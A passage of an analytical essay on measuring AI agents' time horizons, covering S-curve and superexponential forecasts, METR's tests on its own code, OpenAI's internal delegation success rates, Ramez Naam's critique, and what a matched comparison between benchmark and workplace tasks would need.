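Their result depends on the scale they used. They minimised errors in the time horizon itself, so an error of ten minutes counted equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. On that scale every model before 2024 is close to zero, so the latest few models determine the shape of the curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of 50 percent counts about the same for any model.

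An S-shaped curve of this kind is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The best time horizons were around two hours in June 2025, so a curve that was steepest then would have a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was above five hours.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model in which progress in basic language models multiplies progress in reasoning. In this version, reasoning improves fastest in June 2026, and growth then slows unless somebody makes a new breakthrough. They presented both curves as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as forecasts of their own. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a later plateau is still consistent with the data, but Ge and colleagues' estimate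 of when it would begin was too early.

#### The change of pace in 2024

Lewis also suspects that how the suite was built explains why time horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly single-step SWAA tasks, while HCAST tasks need many steps. A small improvement at each step makes a large difference over a long task. For example, if the success rate per step rises from 98 to 99 percent, the chance of completing 50 steps in a row rises from 36 to 61 percent. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up once agents had mastered the SWAA tasks.

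The timing is a problem for this explanation. In March 2023, GPT-4 already passed 98 percent of SWAA tasks and 23 percent of HCAST tasks. A change at that point could make growth after GPT-4 look faster than growth before it, but it could not easily explain a further change in 2024 or later.

### An agent with an infinite time horizon

Kwa and colleagues argue that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially if developers ever build artificial general intelligence. Suppose an agent succeeds in at least half of its attempts at every task that expert humans can do, however long the task takes them. Its time horizon is then infinite, because its success rate never falls below 50 percent at any task length. A 12-hour horizon cannot become infinite through any finite number of doublings. An agent with an infinite horizon may still be unable to do tasks that no person can do.

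For an agent to reach an infinite time horizon with a finite improvement in capability, later doublings must require less and less progress. This is plausible if an agent that can manage a 10-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a 20-year one. Ajeya Cotra has observed that long projects are also easier to divide into parts. If each doubling takes 10 percent less effort than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as much effort as the first. If the first doubling takes seven months and the rate of effort stays constant, the time horizon would then become infinite in just under six years.

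The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, reports that making all doublings equally hard, instead of each taking 8 percent less effort than the last, moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045, with the other settings at their defaults. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns that changing the parameter can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

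The same LessWrong post argues that the time horizon may always remain finite. Long tasks are often harder to understand, which a sufficiently intelligent agent could overcome, but they also contain more steps. If each step carries any risk of an error that the agent cannot repair, the chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. With a constant failure rate, as in Toby Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a ten-year project would make a fatal error about once in 29,000 hours of human work. Doubling its time horizon would require halving that rate, so later doublings would not necessarily get easier.

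Kwa and colleagues' argument also depends on what "as capable as people" means. People often fail at very ambitious projects. If skilled people completed only one in five of the ten-year projects they started, an agent that matched them would also complete one in five, so its 50 percent time horizon would be shorter than ten years. The argument holds only if the agent succeeds at least half the time even on tasks where most people fail.

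*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, another LessWrong post, points out that even a superintelligence could have a finite time horizon of thousands or millions of years. If building a superintelligence required faster-than-exponential growth, the author would take this mainly as evidence that AI is not currently on course for one.

At the upper end of the scale, doubling the time horizon from one year to two could require almost no improvement or a halving of the failure rate. The faster growth reported in 2026 does not show which is closer to the truth. Doublings may have become easier, or developers may have been progressing faster, with more computing power and AI doing part of the research. Either would shorten the time between doublings on METR's chart.

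## Whether the figure holds on real work

An agent with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the two-hour tasks in METR's suite, but whether it would also complete half of the two-hour jobs at a company is harder to determine. METR tested this on a small scale with work on its own software, and the result depended on which people it timed doing the work.

### METR's test on its own code

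Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of pull requests from METR's internal code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which its maintainers check before accepting. The models could not have seen the solutions in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix the problems. Agents did worse than METR's success curve predicts from the maintainers' times, but about as well as it predicts from the contractors' times.

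Suppose a maintainer can fix a fault in ten minutes. By the same ratios, a contractor would need between 50 minutes and three hours. For an agent with a two-hour time horizon and the usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve gives a 90 percent chance of success on this repair if it is counted as a ten-minute task, 68 percent if it is counted as a 50-minute task and 41 percent if it is counted as a three-hour task.

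How long a task takes therefore depends on which person does it. ErnestScribbler estimates that even among METR's baseliners, the typical difference between two people is large enough to change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The difference between newcomers and maintainers is much larger. If the ratios from METR's code held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

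Agents probably match the contractors because they also start without knowing the code. A contractor who stays on the project gets faster, but an agent that starts each task afresh has to relearn the code unless somebody gives it good notes.

The experiment covered a few problems in one organisation's code and used agents from early 2025 or earlier. The ratio of 5 to 18 may also be too high for long projects, where learning the code takes a smaller share of the time.

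### Messier tasks and stricter graders

The tasks in METR's suite are also less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In the failed runs the researchers read, agents seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they had not been given.

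However, agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. Messiness therefore seems to shorten time horizons without slowing their growth, at least on tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out much slower progress across the full range of work that software engineers do.

METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. In August 2025, METR published a comparison in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but METR's reviewers thought none of it was ready to merge. The code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules.

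When the agent's code passed the tests, METR estimated that making it ready to merge would take another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. None of the code met the maintainers' stricter standard, although it could still have saved a developer a good deal of work. A time horizon based on the tests would be far longer than one based on what maintainers accept, and neither would measure how much time the agent saves.

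### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can observe agents on a much wider range of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that the company's staff give them without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

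These rates are far lower than the latest time horizons suggest. The next table assumes that OpenAI's agents in October had a time horizon of 40 hours, the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, and a slope of 0.6. The middle column also assumes that OpenAI's hours are for researchers who already know the code, and that a newcomer would need 5 to 18 times as long.

| Human time | Predicted, if the hours are a newcomer's | Predicted, if the hours are an insider's | OpenAI's figure for October |
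|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 91% | 45% to 71% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 84% | 31% to 57% | 35% |

The difference between insiders and newcomers could thus explain most or all of the shortfall, but only if the ratio between them is near the top of METR's range. The ratio is probably lower for OpenAI's tasks, which are longer than small repairs, so something else is likely making them harder for agents too.

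One cause may be that OpenAI counts a task as unaided only if nobody intervenes. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report had needed human help, so counting assisted successes more than doubled the success rate. The report's charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could raise or lower the rate.

The growth from March to October is also hard to interpret. The mix of delegated tasks changed, and researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle well. If so, success would have risen even without better models. Researchers may also have handed over harder work, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

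Success rates also varied greatly between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this gap would be as large as the one METR's curve predicts for a 16-fold difference in task length. The weak result was in software engineering, the field that METR's suite covers best, so a time horizon for "software" can be badly wrong for a particular kind of programming.

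### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam uses these internal figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He converted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into time horizons at 80 percent success and compared them with the companies' own data. The converted time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The time horizons forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

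Naam took Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes how it built and tested the model. Naam also compares the converted time horizon for the most capable models on 1 September, 26.7 hours, with the companies' internal 80 percent time horizons. It was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. These ratios are less informative than the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare the best models from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google use.

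Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Agents were automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

#### How much of the gap is real

Naam's larger figures are extrapolated from index scores, not measured on METR's tasks, but this is probably not the main reason for the gap. A ratio of 33 and an internal figure of 12 minutes imply a converted time horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models. The conversion looks reasonable, because if GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours and the usual ratio between the 50 and 80 percent time horizons holds, its 80 percent time horizon is between 7 and 10 hours.

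It matters more whose hours these are. If the companies' times are for their own researchers, applying METR's ratio, which ranges from 5 to 18, would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Critics of Naam's post also suggested that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. People had completed most of the tasks in METR's original suite, so those were possible, but research involves many attempts that nobody could make succeed.

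Impossible tasks shorten the 80 percent time horizon more than the 50 percent one. Suppose 15 percent of tasks of every length are impossible, and an agent's results on the rest follow METR's usual curve. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, the agent would have to complete 94 percent of the possible ones. The impossible tasks would reduce its 80 percent time horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and its 50 percent time horizon to two-thirds.

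Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. OpenAI's success rates for March and October can be used to check how much this depends on the choice of 80 percent. The next table uses METR's curve, fitted to the two success rates for each month. The fit treats all tasks in a group as equally long, about 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other. Each figure is the geometric mean of the shortest and longest lengths in the group's range.

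| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling of human time | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50 percent time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent time horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 3.6-month doubling that Faisal reported for recent models. The 80 percent time horizon hardly changed, because the curve became flatter. These figures are rough because they come from two points a month, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, and the table shows how Naam could find very slow growth while agents' success on tasks of several hours roughly doubled.

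The slopes are close to those on METR's suite and much steeper than the one Mertens and colleagues found in their survey of ordinary jobs. The time a task takes a human therefore seems to predict failure on real research tasks at OpenAI, even if agents succeed much less often at a given task length than they do on METR's suite.

Naam is right that nobody should use a time horizon from METR's suite, or one converted from an index, to predict the length of task a company can hand to an agent. Most of the gap could come from differences in the people, the tasks and the definition of success, so the comparison does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

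Companies do not agree on what to count. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, which Anthropic judges partly from Claude's own ratings. The figure is a share of work, weighted by human time, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent.

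### Tasks that need judgment

All these figures concern tasks that somebody has already decided are worth doing. Researchers also have to choose what to work on and recognise a good result. Developers find it harder to train models in these skills than in coding or mathematics, because it can take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in METR's update of 20 November 2026. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests. He was not surprised by the results and thought much more work was needed.

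The two results do not give a time horizon for judgment. If every design fails, nobody can tell how close the models are to producing a useful one. The design result would also be more informative if METR's staff scored designs from people and models together, without knowing which was which, since professional researchers also produce plenty of unhelpful ideas. Grading arguments is a short task for a person, so the models' weakness there is hard to explain by task length. That weakness is better evidence that some abilities that matter in research have little to do with how long a task takes.

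OpenAI staff described a similar weakness in interviews for the company's November report, criticising agents' research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from people who build the models, but they are a reason not to treat poor judgment as a permanent limit.

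### What a matched comparison would need

To find out whether a time horizon holds on real work, researchers would have to test the same agent on METR's suite and on a sample of tasks from a workplace, while keeping everything else as similar as possible:

- They would draw the workplace tasks at random from a list that staff had written before anyone decided what to delegate. Otherwise the result would partly measure how well people choose tasks for agents.
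- They would time both newcomers and experienced staff on these tasks, to find out how much of any gap comes from knowing the code.
- The same judges would assess the work of people and agents without knowing who had done it. On programming tasks they would record both whether the code passed the tests and whether a maintainer would accept it.
- They would fix the rules for human help and uncertain outcomes in advance, and use people's failures to estimate how many tasks are impossible.

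In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tried part of such a design by randomly assigning participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

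People give different tasks to different models, which affects OpenAI's figures. Random assignment removes this problem, but the pilot used a single task and measured people working with AI, so it cannot show how often an agent would succeed alone. A test of the time horizon would need many tasks. With 100 tasks, a measured success rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in the time horizon.

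Timing one person on each of 100 forty-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours and cost about $570,000 at the engineer's wage that Kwa and colleagues use. Timing 100 two-hour tasks would take 200 hours and cost about $29,000, and would still be useful. METR's curve predicts that an agent with a 40-hour time horizon would succeed on 93 percent of tasks that take a newcomer two hours. A result near OpenAI's 46 percent would therefore show that the time horizon does not carry over to that workplace, even when the right person is timed.
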